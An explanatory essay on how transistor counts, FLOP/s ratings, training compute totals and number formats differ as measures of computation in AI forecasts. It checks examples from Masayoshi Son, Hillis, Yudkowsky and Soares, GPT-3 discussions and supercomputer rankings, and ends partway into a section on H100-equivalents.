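# Transistor counts and other hardware measures as stand-ins for computation in AI forecasts

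## What transistor counts, FLOP/s and training compute each measure

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on an estimate of how much computation developers will be able to buy in some future year. Computation here means the additions and multiplications that chips perform while a model learns. The figures that are easiest to find describe the hardware instead, such as a chip's transistor count, clock speed or advertised top speed. These figures are all related to the amount of computation, but they measure different things, and each conversion between them requires its own assumptions.

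Forecasters care about computation because it has correlated with AI systems' abilities. Training compute is the total number of operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers until it does its task well. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of it for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that, and the largest models took around 8e23 operations (an 8 followed by 23 zeros). The paper calls compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress, based on earlier research linking the scale of models to what they can do. If that link holds, a forecaster can guess how much compute a future ability will require and project when that much will be available.

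The computation needed to reach a given level of performance also falls as methods improve. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) compares image classifiers by the number of operations each needs to label one picture. AlexNet, from 2012, used 1.42 billion operations and got 56.5% of labels right, while EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, used 1.40 billion and got 79.1% right. These figures are for running a trained model, but the paper also cites an OpenAI analysis in which training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2020 than seven years earlier. Transistor counts and chip ratings don't capture this reduction because they are evidence only of how much computation the hardware can supply.

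### From switches to arithmetic

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. It has three terminals, and the voltage on one determines whether current flows between the other two. The lecture notes *Digital Logic Design I* (Texas A&M University, 2022) compare it to a faucet. Chips represent 1 and 0 as two voltage levels, so the output of some transistors can turn others on and off, which is enough to build logic circuits.

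The small circuits that do this are logic gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs and gives 0 only when both are 1. It needs four transistors, while AND and OR gates need six each. NAND gates alone can compute every other logical function. Nine of them make a full adder, a circuit that adds three single bits (one from each of two numbers, plus a carry from the column before) and gives the result as two bits. A full adder built this way has 36 transistors, and sixteen full adders in a row can add two 16-bit whole numbers using 576. Designers have layouts that use fewer transistors, but the order of magnitude is right. Multiplication takes many such additions, so a unit that multiplies and adds the kind of numbers AI models use needs thousands of transistors.

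Many of a chip's transistors are in circuits that do no arithmetic. TU Delft's *Introduction to FET transistors, CMOS gates and semiconductors* (2024) lists three such circuits, multiplexers, decoders and registers, alongside the adder as parts of a processor. A multiplexer selects which of several signals passes on, a decoder turns a code into a signal on one particular wire, and a register holds bits until another circuit uses them.

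Storage can account for most of a chip's transistors. The usual memory cell on a processor uses six transistors to hold one bit. Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, reports that Intel's Itanium 2 server processor of that year had 592 million transistors and a 9-megabyte cache (a store on the chip for data in frequent use). At six transistors per bit, the cache uses about 450 million transistors, roughly three quarters of the total.

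The share of transistors that hold data is much smaller on a chip built for AI. According to NVIDIA, the full design of its H100 data-centre processor has 80 billion transistors, 60 megabytes of shared cache, and 144 processor blocks with 512 kilobytes of cache and registers each. Holding that much data takes about 6.6 billion transistors, or 8% of the total. This is a minimum, because it leaves out smaller stores and the logic that finds the right cell. The chip also has circuits for moving data to memory and to other chips. NVIDIA doesn't sell an H100 with all 144 blocks in use. One version uses 132 and another 114. Both have 80 billion transistors, but the second is 20% slower according to the launch specifications.

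### Operations, rates and peaks

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some bits holding the digits and others holding an exponent, so a short string of bits can cover very large and very small values. FLOPs measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate at which it is done.

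The literature does not carefully distinguish the amount of computation from its rate. Desislavov and colleagues write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate, and note that people use "compute" for both. They also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do in their ratings. Counting the pair as one operation gives half the figure for the same work.

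Peak performance is the highest FLOP/s a chip could reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. It is calculated from the chip's specifications rather than measured by timing a job. For the faster H100, working with 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's figures imply 132 processor blocks, 4,096 operations per block per cycle, and about 1.83 billion cycles per second, which multiply to 9.89e14 FLOP/s. Number formats have labels such as FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4, which give the number of bits used to represent each number. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second, so a peak rating is hard to interpret without knowing its format.

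Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real job achieves. One reason it falls short of 100% is limited memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At its peak rate, the chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, or about 590 per 16-bit number. A job that does fewer operations on each number it fetches will leave some arithmetic units idle.

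### One H100 over 90 days

The H100's headline peak rating is twice the figure that applies to ordinary training. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) for 16-bit formats, but according to a footnote in the datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity and is half as high without it. A sparse rating includes operations that the chip skips because a value is zero, and it applies only to networks whose zeros fall in a suitable regular pattern. The dense rating, which includes only operations the chip performs, is the right one for ordinary training. Reference notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, list 989.4 teraFLOPS dense and 1,978.9 sparse, and NVIDIA's launch whitepaper gives preliminary figures of 1,000 and 2,000. A fair round number for the dense peak is therefore 1e15 FLOP/s.

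The following example shows the steps from transistors to total computation. It assumes 40% utilisation, but measured values differ from job to job.

| Quantity | Unit | One H100 | Factor that leads to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | transistors | 8.0e10 | about 12,400 FLOP/s per transistor |
| Peak performance (16-bit, dense) | FLOP/s | 9.89e14 | 0.40 utilisation |
| Achieved performance | FLOP/s | 3.96e14 | 7.78 million seconds (90 days) |
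| Total computation | FLOP | 3.1e21 | |

At that pace, the 8e23 FLOP of the largest models that Sevilla and colleagues recorded would occupy about 260 H100s for 90 days.

The first row is a count, the next two are rates and the last is a total, so none can stand in for another. Some of the factors for converting between them depend more on the case than others. The last factor is time, so a rating of 1e15 FLOP/s and a total of 1e15 FLOP describe the same work only if the chip runs at its full rated speed for exactly one second. The first factor, FLOP/s per transistor, depends more on the case. The figure of 12,400 comes from dividing the H100's known peak by its known transistor count, and is not a fixed property of transistors. For 64-bit arithmetic outside the specialised matrix units, NVIDIA rates the same chip at 34 teraFLOPS, which lowers the ratio to 425 even though the transistor count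 is the same.

### Moore's law, as stated and as retold

Moore's law, which is a large part of why people read transistor counts as a measure of speed, began as an observation about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past some point too many chips come out faulty. At any time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. His "components" included resistors and diodes as well as transistors. He mentioned speed only briefly, in a section on heat, where he noted that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit area.

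Ten years later, Moore revised the pace in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three causes: a factor of 20 from larger chips, 32 from finer lines, and about 100 from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less space. He thought the gains from cleverness were nearly used up and expected a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His forecast has held up well for transistors per chip. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per processor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

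People other than Moore introduced the version of his law about speed. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, traces part of the shift to the rise of the microprocessor. Processors pack their transistors less densely than memory chips do, so the two did not fit on one scale of density, and analysts began graphing processors by total transistors or by millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Both curves came to be called Moore's law, but speed can rise without any increase in transistors. In Mollick's example, Intel's 486 processor ran at 20 MIPS in 1989, and later models with the same number of transistors reached 27 in 1990 and 41 in 1991.

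By 1997, people routinely confused component counts with computing power. The interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997) described Moore's law as a doubling of "computer power" each year. Moore answered in terms of components and added that he had never given the often-quoted figure of 18 months. Microprocessor Report describes that figure as a compromise between Moore's 12 months and his later 24. In remarks reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore thought it came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and each transistor also got faster, performance would double every 18 months. In an interview with Engineer Live, Moore said only that it "probably" came from House. Moore's account is still more believable, since he was at Intel and his account gives a reason for the number.

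House's version was a separate claim because it also depended on transistors getting faster as they shrank. It held up well for a long time. Our World in Data reports that the computational capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. But according to The Chip Letter, the scaling that made transistors faster ended around 2006, after which performance gains slowed while transistor counts kept climbing. The choice of version matters even in a short forecast. Over ten years, doubling every 24 months gives a factor of 32, while doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 100.

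## Finding out which quantity a forecast has counted

A forecast that quotes a transistor count or a clock speed can still be right, depending on how the forecaster uses the figure. In a substitution, the forecaster enters the figure where the calculation needs FLOP or FLOP/s, so the answer is off by the missing conversion factor. In a stand-in, the forecaster knows that the figure isn't computation but uses it because the two have tended to rise together, so the forecast is as reliable as that relationship. In loose wording, the calculation is sound and only the stated unit is wrong.

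A reader can tell these apart by finding the line where the units change and redoing the arithmetic there. Someone who mistook the H100's 80 billion transistors for its FLOP/s would underestimate its speed by a factor of about 12,400. The mistake would make computation look much scarcer than it is, though it would be easy to notice on a current chip.

A brief search of the web and research preprints found no published forecast that enters a transistor count as FLOP. The charge that AI forecasters do this is therefore undocumented, though such a short search can't rule it out. The closest documented mistake was to treat a total amount of computation as a rate when comparing GPT-3 with the brain.

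Some forecasters handle the conversion openly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a table on three generations of NVIDIA chips has one row for transistors per dollar and another for FLOP/s per transistor. Between the A100 and its successor, the H100, transistors per dollar slipped from 1.9 million to 1.8 million, while FLOP/s per transistor rose 2.2 times. Anyone tracking transistors per dollar alone would have seen no progress, although on the table's own figures a dollar bought about twice the FLOP/s. (The H100 entry, 25,000 FLOP/s per transistor, is double the 12,400 above because it matches the chip's sparse rating.)

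Loose wording is more common and usually harmless. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, cites an estimate that all the AI hardware in the world can do at most 1e22 FLOP/s, and correctly converts this to 3e29 FLOP per year. It then sets the model's starting supply of computation at "1e28 FLOP", with no mention of a year, although it gives the requirement for automating a first task in FLOP per year. The supply seems to be a yearly amount too. Adding "per year" to the label would fix the problem without changing any number.

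### Son's transistors and neurons

In a 2010 speech published by SoftBank, the Japanese technology group he founded, Masayoshi Son based a forecast of superhuman AI on transistor counts. He argued that brain cells work by the same mechanism as transistors, which are either on or off. He put the human cerebrum at about 30 billion cells and used Moore's law to predict that a chip would have more than 30 billion transistors in 2018. He said he had done the same calculation 20 years earlier and got the same answer.

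Son repeated the argument in February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade show in Barcelona. Sabin reports in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity* that Son told the audience the brain's hardware had not improved in thousands of years, while chips would have a million times more transistors within 30 years. Son thought machines with a million times more "binary systems" would be smarter than people. He predicted that by 2047 a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000, which he called superintelligence.

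Son uses the transistor count to estimate when chips will match brains, then extends it by 30 years to get the million-fold lead from which he infers superintelligence. The IQ figure doesn't follow from either calculation, and some news reports misstated the numbers. Total Telecom reported 30 times more transistors instead of a million times more, and Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported an IQ 1,000 times the human average, though an IQ of 10,000 would be 100 times the average.

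Chips passed 30 billion transistors roughly on schedule. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists totals of 169, 432 and 640 billion, which appear to be for servers with eight chips each. Dividing by eight gives about 21 billion transistors for NVIDIA's V100 of 2017, 54 billion for the A100 of 2020 and 80 billion for the H100. NVIDIA's leading chip therefore passed 30 billion about two years later than Son forecast, though another company's may have done so sooner.

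Son's figure for neurons was too low. The usual estimate for the whole brain is 86 billion, slightly more than the number of transistors in an H100. But that is only 2.9 times his figure, a difference that growth in transistor counts would cover in about three years if they double every two years. Son told the Barcelona audience that he wasn't worried about having the exact number, and he was right not to be.

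Son's growth rate is a bigger problem. On slides from SoftBank (2015), an axis labelled "Number of cells (No. of transistors)" runs from 3 billion in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018 and 3 quadrillion in 2040. The count doubles every 2.4 years until 2018 and every 16 months after that, which averages to a doubling every 18 months over the full 30 years. At the pre-2018 rate, the count in 2040 would be about 17 trillion, and the slide's figure is nearly 180 times that. Moore credited the 18-month figure to Dave House, who was describing performance. Son seems to have applied a trend in performance to transistor counts.

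The weakest step is treating a transistor as the equal of a neuron. *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015), by a professor of biomedical engineering, accepted that chips would soon hold as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but objected that a single neuron handles information in a far more complex way than one transistor or logic gate. Son also counts neurons even though he locates the on/off mechanism in the synapses, the connections between them. A neuron has on the order of 1,000 synapses, so counting synapses would raise the threshold to 30 trillion. That is ten more doublings, which at Moore's pace would move the date from 2018 to 2038.

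Son uses the transistor count as a stand-in, treating it as a direct measure of brain power and never converting it to FLOP. In the 2010 speech, as Quartz reported it, he reasoned that people have 30 billion times more brain cells than an amoeba, and that within a century people would rank below amoebas when compared with a chip. He thought machines would need more than switches, and expected "brain computers" that would gather data and write their own programs. SiliconANGLE's *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010) also noted that a learning machine would need more than binary switches. But Son based his dates on the count alone, with no estimate of when the programs would arrive.

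Fortune (2017) quotes Son telling the Barcelona audience, "This is why I spent $32 billion", meaning his purchase of the chip designer ARM. Total Telecom reported that the same belief was behind the $100 billion Vision Fund. By late 2017, according to Quartz, SoftBank had also invested in NVIDIA and was close to a stake of nearly $10 billion in Uber. The returns on these investments are poor evidence about the forecast, since a chip company can do well whether or not a transistor is equivalent to a neuron. The forecast date of 2047 hasn't arrived yet. Faster progress in AI than most people expected in 2017 wouldn't vindicate the method either, because a transistor count doesn't measure what the chips compute or how well.

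### Hillis and the idle transistors

Son's comparison also leaves out speed, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. The computer designer Danny Hillis included speed in his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1985), and the result made him distrust the whole calculation. He put the brain at 1e10 neurons, each switching at most 1,000 times a second, or at most 1e13 switching events per second in total. A large computer of the time had up to 1e9 transistors, each able to switch 1e9 times a second, or up to 1e18 in total. By this measure, the computer should have been 100,000 times more powerful than the brain (Hillis wrote 10,000, apparently a slip). Yet the fastest computers would have needed days to describe a picture in one sentence, which a person does with almost no effort.

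Hillis thought the calculation went wrong mainly because nearly all the transistors were idle. Most of them were in the memory, where the machine read only a few locations at a time. The processor was busy, but it took up only 2 or 3% of the silicon. Hillis estimated that the actual number of switching events was less than 0.1% of the theoretical figure. He also expected the waste to get worse, because designers found it easy to add memory and hard to enlarge the processor. He proposed a machine that would combine the two, with up to a million small cells that each store and process data.

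Idle transistors explain only part of the gap, even on Hillis's numbers. A tenth of one percent of 1e18 is 1e15, so the real machine could still have had up to 100 times as many switching events as the brain. Hillis acknowledged that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking. A neuron firing also probably does more computation than a transistor switching, as Loeb argued. If so, the two rates are in different units and their ratio means little.

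Hillis's 1e18 is a peak rate, like a chip's advertised FLOP/s, and it covers a whole computer, including memory. Son counted the transistors on one chip. This difference matters a great deal for a modern AI processor such as the H100, whose 80 gigabytes of main memory are on separate chips with about one transistor per bit. Counting those chips would add about 640 billion transistors to the processor's 80 billion without adding any FLOP/s.

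### A thousand "transistor operations"

A more recent argument used transistor speed without the count. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the danger of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even an unusually fast neuron fires only about 100 times. They argue that even if it took 1,000 "transistor operations" to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could still think human-quality thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person. A billion switches per second divided by 1,000 is equivalent to a million spikes per second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's 100.

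The passage annoyed some technical readers, one of whom called it an "egregious error" and another "utterly false". Their main complaint was that 1,000 is much too low. Switching a transistor is a far smaller operation than a FLOP, and a spike reaches about 1,000 synapses, so even one FLOP per synapse makes 1,000 FLOP per spike. One commenter thought the true number of transistor operations was well over 1,000 and didn't rule out billions. If the 1,000 is a total, this objection is correct. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has thousands of logic gates, so 1,000 multiplications would involve millions of transistors.

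The defenders replied that the 1,000 is the number of steps that have to happen one after another, not a total, and that any number of transistors can take part in each step. One of them took "transistor operations" to mean clock cycles, the ticks that synchronize a processor's circuits. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the book's online supplement. They ask the reader to imagine hundreds of transistors changing state 1,000 times "in series" for each spike. They say they weren't predicting how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron, and that the illustration leaves out the work of deciding whether to fire. They would be surprised if the shortest chain of flips for that decision were much longer than 1,000.

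These two versions of the defence differ slightly because a signal usually passes through several gates in one clock cycle, so 1,000 cycles allow a longer chain than 1,000 flips do. Both correctly distinguish the total number of operations from the longest chain that must run in sequence. In a simple model, a neuron multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2,000 FLOP. With enough circuits, all the multiplications can happen at once, and adding the results in pairs takes ten rounds (1,000 numbers become 500, then 250, and so on), so the longest chain is 11 operations. At about eight clock cycles per operation, a figure one of the defenders gave, this chain takes 88 cycles, far fewer than the 1,000 allowed. A real neuron may well need a longer chain.

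The critic who had written "utterly false" withdrew the objection and called the book's argument directionally correct. Another critic disputed the withdrawal but, after hearing the serial reading, accepted that he might have misunderstood which argument the book was making. On the other side, a commenter who explained that "modern hardware" in the passage refers only to transistors agreed that the claim would be obviously wrong about actual AI chips and the systems built from them.

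Ege Erdil had made the case about actual chips in an earlier post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. An A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, but it needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A typical language model performs around 200 of these large multiplications in sequence to produce one token (a word or part of a word), which takes 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles. At that rate, it produces 50 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that clock speed is a poor guide to the speed of thought and that throughput, measured in FLOP or FLOP/s, is a better one.

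An engineer replied that a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network could run a million times faster than a brain. He estimated that such a machine for a model with 175 billion connections would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. Erdil considered this speculative, partly because signals take time to cross that much silicon. Much of the disagreement goes away once each side says which hardware it means, since Yudkowsky and Soares were describing what transistors physically allow and Erdil was describing what people could buy.

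One of the critics' calculations has the same kind of error. A commenter imagined 7,000 fully connected neurons and treated one round of firing as the multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. That takes about 7e11 FLOP, which he estimated at a millisecond on an H100, or a million clock cycles. But the state of the neurons at one moment is a list of 7,000 numbers, so a round of firing multiplies one matrix by one list. This takes 2 × 7,000², or about 1e8 FLOP, 7,000 times less. Another commenter noticed the error. The larger figure would be right for running 7,000 copies of the network at once.

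However, the time doesn't shrink by the same factor. At its peak rate the H100 would finish 1e8 FLOP in a tenth of a microsecond, but it first has to fetch 49 million connection strengths from memory. At two bytes each they take up 98 megabytes, too much for the chip's shared cache, and at 3.35 trillion bytes per second they take 29 microseconds to arrive. A fast neuron fires every 10 milliseconds, so the chip would run this network about 340 times faster than the brain does. That is more than the ten times implied by the commenter's figure but still well below 10,000, and the network has only 7,000 neurons.

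### A total mistaken for a rate

Confusion between FLOP and FLOP/s is easier to document, because people have made the mistake in public and been corrected. A 2023 online post, *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same amount of compute...*, started from estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom of the speed needed to simulate a brain in real time. These range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse simulation to 1e43 for one that tracks single molecules. According to the post, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, needed 1e15 "FLOPS" to run and 1e23 "FLOPS" to train. A note added that training it in one second would take 1e30. The post concluded that GPT-3 and the brain both fall between 1e15 and 1e30, and asked whether this was a coincidence.

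The figure of 1e30 is too high by a factor of about three million. Training GPT-3 took a total of about 3e23 FLOP, so doing it in one second would require 3e23 FLOP/s. The author apparently mistook the total for a rate and multiplied it by the length of the training run, since 1e23 times 1e7 seconds (about four months) is 1e30. The total already covered the whole run, so this counted its length twice.

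The post's lower figure, 1e15, seems to be the computation GPT-3 needs to process about 1,000 tokens. As one reply explained, GPT-3 has about 2e11 parameters and needs around 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 1e12 FLOP per token. If a person writes one token per second, GPT-3 matches that pace at 1e12 FLOP/s, two or three orders of magnitude below the replier's own estimate for the brain. Another reply objected to comparing the total computation used in training with the brain's computation per second. The per-second figure should be compared with the computation used to run the model, and training with the computation a brain does over a lifetime, which is about a billion times longer than a second. With these corrections the coincidence mostly disappears, and it was never a close match because the range from 1e15 to 1e30 covers 15 orders of magnitude.

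A forecast can mistake a total number of operations (FLOP) for a rate (FLOP/s), especially when both are abbreviated as "FLOPs". *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs" – use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead* complains that writers on AI use it for both. When a reader asked for a case where this had caused confusion, the author quoted a chat message that compared the brain's speed with GPT-3's training total and gave both in "flops". Another commenter worked out that GPT-3's figure of 1e23 had to be a total, because the fastest supercomputer of the time reached only about 1e18 FLOP/s. This check works for most large training runs, because a total accumulated over months is usually far above the rate any machine can reach.

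Not everyone thought the spelling mattered much. One commenter guessed that it raised the amount of confusion by 25 to 50% from a small base. Another, who publishes estimates of training compute, said that readers often mistook his totals for a measure of performance. He thought this was partly because they didn't understand what he had measured. The GPT-3 post supports his explanation, because its author knew that training had taken months and included them in the calculation. A clearer abbreviation might not have prevented the confusion.

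### Questions that expose the error

A hardware figure in a forecast may be a count, a rate or a total. If the text doesn't make clear which it is, a reader can work out what would change it. Running the machine for twice as long would double a total but not affect a rate, and a faster clock would raise a rate without adding transistors. When an author compares two figures that respond differently to these changes, a conversion is missing.

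A forecast's figure also depends on which operation it counts. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some authors count each multiply-add as one operation rather than two, which halves the figure. *GATE* bases its requirement for automating a first task on an early character-reading network that used 260,000 multiply-adds per character. At 20 characters per second, this makes 1.6e14 multiply-adds per year, or 3.3e14 FLOP. *GATE* gives 6e14 FLOP, which matches neither, but it describes the estimate as loose and rounds it up to 1e15.

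The question has no exact answer for brains. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure in FLOP/s is a rough translation. Open Philanthropy has cautioned that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" can mean several different things.

A reader also needs to know which hardware the figure describes. It might be a single transistor, a chip, a computer with its memory, or every AI chip in the world, and it might be hardware that exists or hardware that physics would permit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) settles nearly all of this in a one-sentence definition. It measures a supercomputer by the advertised maximum FLOP/s of its AI chips, without sparsity and in a stated number format, added up over all the chips in the system. The definition shows that the figure is a rate, that the operations are floating-point ones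 of a known size, and that the figure is a maximum that real jobs won't reach.

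## Putting chips on one scale before comparing them

A chip's FLOP/s rating is incomplete unless it specifies the number format, whether the figure is dense or sparse, the assumed clock speed, and whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. Without these details, two people can look up the same chip and find figures that differ by a factor of thousands.

NVIDIA's GB300 is a convenient example because it sells widely. By Epoch AI's estimates, buyers spent about $32 billion on it in the last quarter of 2025, more than on any other AI chip. Lockwood lists these peak ratings for it, in trillions of operations per second:

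| Format | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.3 | – |
| FP32 | 80 | – |
| TF32 (a shortened FP32) | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| FP16 and BF16 (two 16-bit formats) | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| FP8 and FP6 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| FP4 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| INT8 (whole numbers) | 165 | 330 |

The sparse FP4 rating is about 15,000 times the FP64 rating. Among just the 16-, 8- and 4-bit floating-point formats, the highest rating is still eight times the lowest.

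A chip's rating depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. FP8 and INT8 both use 8 bits, but the GB300 does FP8 operations 30 times faster. As R&D World points out, using fewer bits increases speed only where the hardware and software support the format. A sparse rating is usually double the dense one, but the GB300's sparse FP4 rating is only a third higher, at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s compared with 15,000 trillion. Halving the sparse rating would therefore give a dense rating of 10,000 trillion, which is too low. Halving does work for the chip's predecessor, the B200. NVIDIA rates eight B200s at 144,000 trillion FLOP/s in sparse FP4 and 72,000 trillion in dense.

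The choice of number format can reverse a trend. NVIDIA rates eight B200s at 296 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, but eight B300s (the same chip as in the GB300, at slightly lower power) at only 10 trillion, about a thirtieth as much. The dense FP4 rating rose by half from the B200 to the B300.

Clock speed has a smaller effect, and the multiply-add convention changes a figure only by a factor of two. The unofficial specification page prettydev-gpu gives the B300 18,944 arithmetic units for ordinary 32-bit work, a base clock of 1.665 billion cycles per second and a boost clock of 2.032 billion. If each unit does one multiply-add per cycle, counted as two operations, the chip reaches 77 trillion FLOP/s at the boost clock and 63 trillion at the base clock. NVIDIA's figure is 75 trillion, so the company evidently assumed a clock near the boost speed. Whether a chip sustains that speed depends on its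 owner's settings. John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* notes that the H100's real peak varies with the limits on its power and frequency.

### Exascale and zettascale machines

An exascale computer does at least 1e18 FLOP/s, and a zettascale computer would do 1e21. Supercomputer centres use these terms for 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic. The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the leader in November 2026 was China's LineShine, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. Only five machines had reached 1 exaFLOP/s, and all 500 together totalled 19.57 exaFLOP/s.

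NVIDIA advertises a data centre of 40,000 Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300, at "2 ZFLOPS". This is a sparse 4-bit rating, so it isn't comparable with the 64-bit total for the whole TOP500, which is 100 times smaller. NVIDIA's table for the same data centre lists 160 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. It lists no 64-bit figure, but at NVIDIA's rating of 33 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the total would be 1.3 exaFLOP/s, less than LineShine alone. NVIDIA also quotes 200 trillion FLOP/s per chip for 64-bit matrix multiplication, apparently emulated on the low-precision units, which would raise the total to 8 exaFLOP/s.

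Figures on both scales are available for Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. OLCF, the centre that runs it, rates Lux at 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4, 20 in FP8 and 0.317 in FP64. On the TOP500's test it achieved 0.221 exaFLOP/s, which put it 14th. Comparing Lux's FP4 rating with LineShine's TOP500 score would make Lux look 18 times faster, although it is ten times slower on the same test. Most of the gap between Lux's FP4 rating and its own test score comes from the number format, and the rest comes from comparing a peak rating with a measured result.

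News coverage often compares low-precision figures directly with 64-bit ones. VentureBeat's *MIPS to exaflops in just 40 years* compared NVIDIA's "one exaflop" rack of 72 Blackwell chips with Frontier, a supercomputer that filled a hall at Oak Ridge in 2022. At the B200's 64-bit rating, the 72 chips total about 0.0027 exaFLOP/s, and Frontier's HPL score is 500 times that. R&D World called it "fundamentally misleading" to compare a Google AI system's 42.5 exaFLOP/s in FP8 with a supercomputer's roughly 2 exaFLOP/s in FP64.

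Converting a cluster's FP4 figure to FP64 requires knowing which chip it uses. Oracle expects its Zettascale10 cluster to reach 16 zettaFLOP/s in FP4. The heise online article *Zettascale10* converts this to 32 exaFLOP/s in FP64, assuming perfect scaling, and concludes that the cluster would still be the fastest supercomputer in the world by far. The article divides by 500, which is right for the B200. The divisor for the GB300 is about 15,000, so a GB300 cluster with the same FP4 figure would reach only about 1 exaFLOP/s in FP64. The two clusters would be much alike for AI work, because both chips have a dense FP8 rating of a quarter of their sparse FP4 rating, which gives either cluster about 4 zettaFLOP/s in dense FP8.

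Some AI machines are also exascale by the stricter measure. Cook puts the first 100,000 H100s of xAI's Colossus at a theoretical 6 exaFLOP/s in FP64, more than three times the HPL score of the American supercomputer El Capitan. The same number of GB300s would reach only 0.13 exaFLOP/s in FP64, though they are 2.5 times faster than H100s in the 16-bit formats. A 64-bit scale suits physics simulations, but it greatly understates how fast newer AI machines are at AI work.

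It also makes LineShine look stronger than it is for AI. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists a second result for the machine, 7.92 exaFLOP/s on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic. This is only 3.6 times its 64-bit score because, as Tom's Hardware explains, LineShine has no accelerator chips. About 8,000 H100s have the same combined peak speed at 16 bits. Comparing their peak with LineShine's measured speed somewhat favours the H100s, but Colossus started with 100,000 of them.

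### Total processing performance

One way to put different formats on a common scale is to give longer numbers more weight. Total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use to score chips, does this with a simple formula:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The first two terms together give the dense rating on a chip's specification sheet, in trillions of FLOP/s.

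An H100 does 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling this gives its dense rating of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. On 8-bit numbers it does 989.4 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the rating is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and the TPP is again about 15,830. Without the bit length, the same chip would look twice as fast when its maker quoted the 8-bit figure. (The H100's sparse 16-bit rating is also 1,979 trillion, so that number alone doesn't identify the format.)

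The correction is exact only if halving the number of bits doubles the rate. Chips usually behave this way, but some newer ones don't always. The GB300 has a TPP of 83 in FP64, 40,000 in FP16 and FP8, and 60,000 in FP4, where it runs three times as fast as in FP8. A Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits. For these chips, a TPP figure has to be given with its format, just as a FLOP/s figure does.

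The choice of number format affects Epoch AI's estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips, measured in TPP, has grown by 49% per year since 2023. Epoch AI gives the GB300 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar in late 2025, and the older GB200 1.76 times. It uses a price of $26,000 for the H100, and elsewhere it puts the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. These figures imply that one GB300 counts as nearly four H100s, which fits its TPP of 60,000 at FP4 but not its TPP of 40,000 at FP8. At FP8, the GB300 would offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than the GB200, so its apparent gain over the GB200 exists only for buyers who can use FP4.

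### H100-equivalents

Many forecasts express a stock of mixed chips as the number of H100s with the same total rated performance. This unit is easier to picture than 1e22 FLOP/s, but not everyone defines it the same way.

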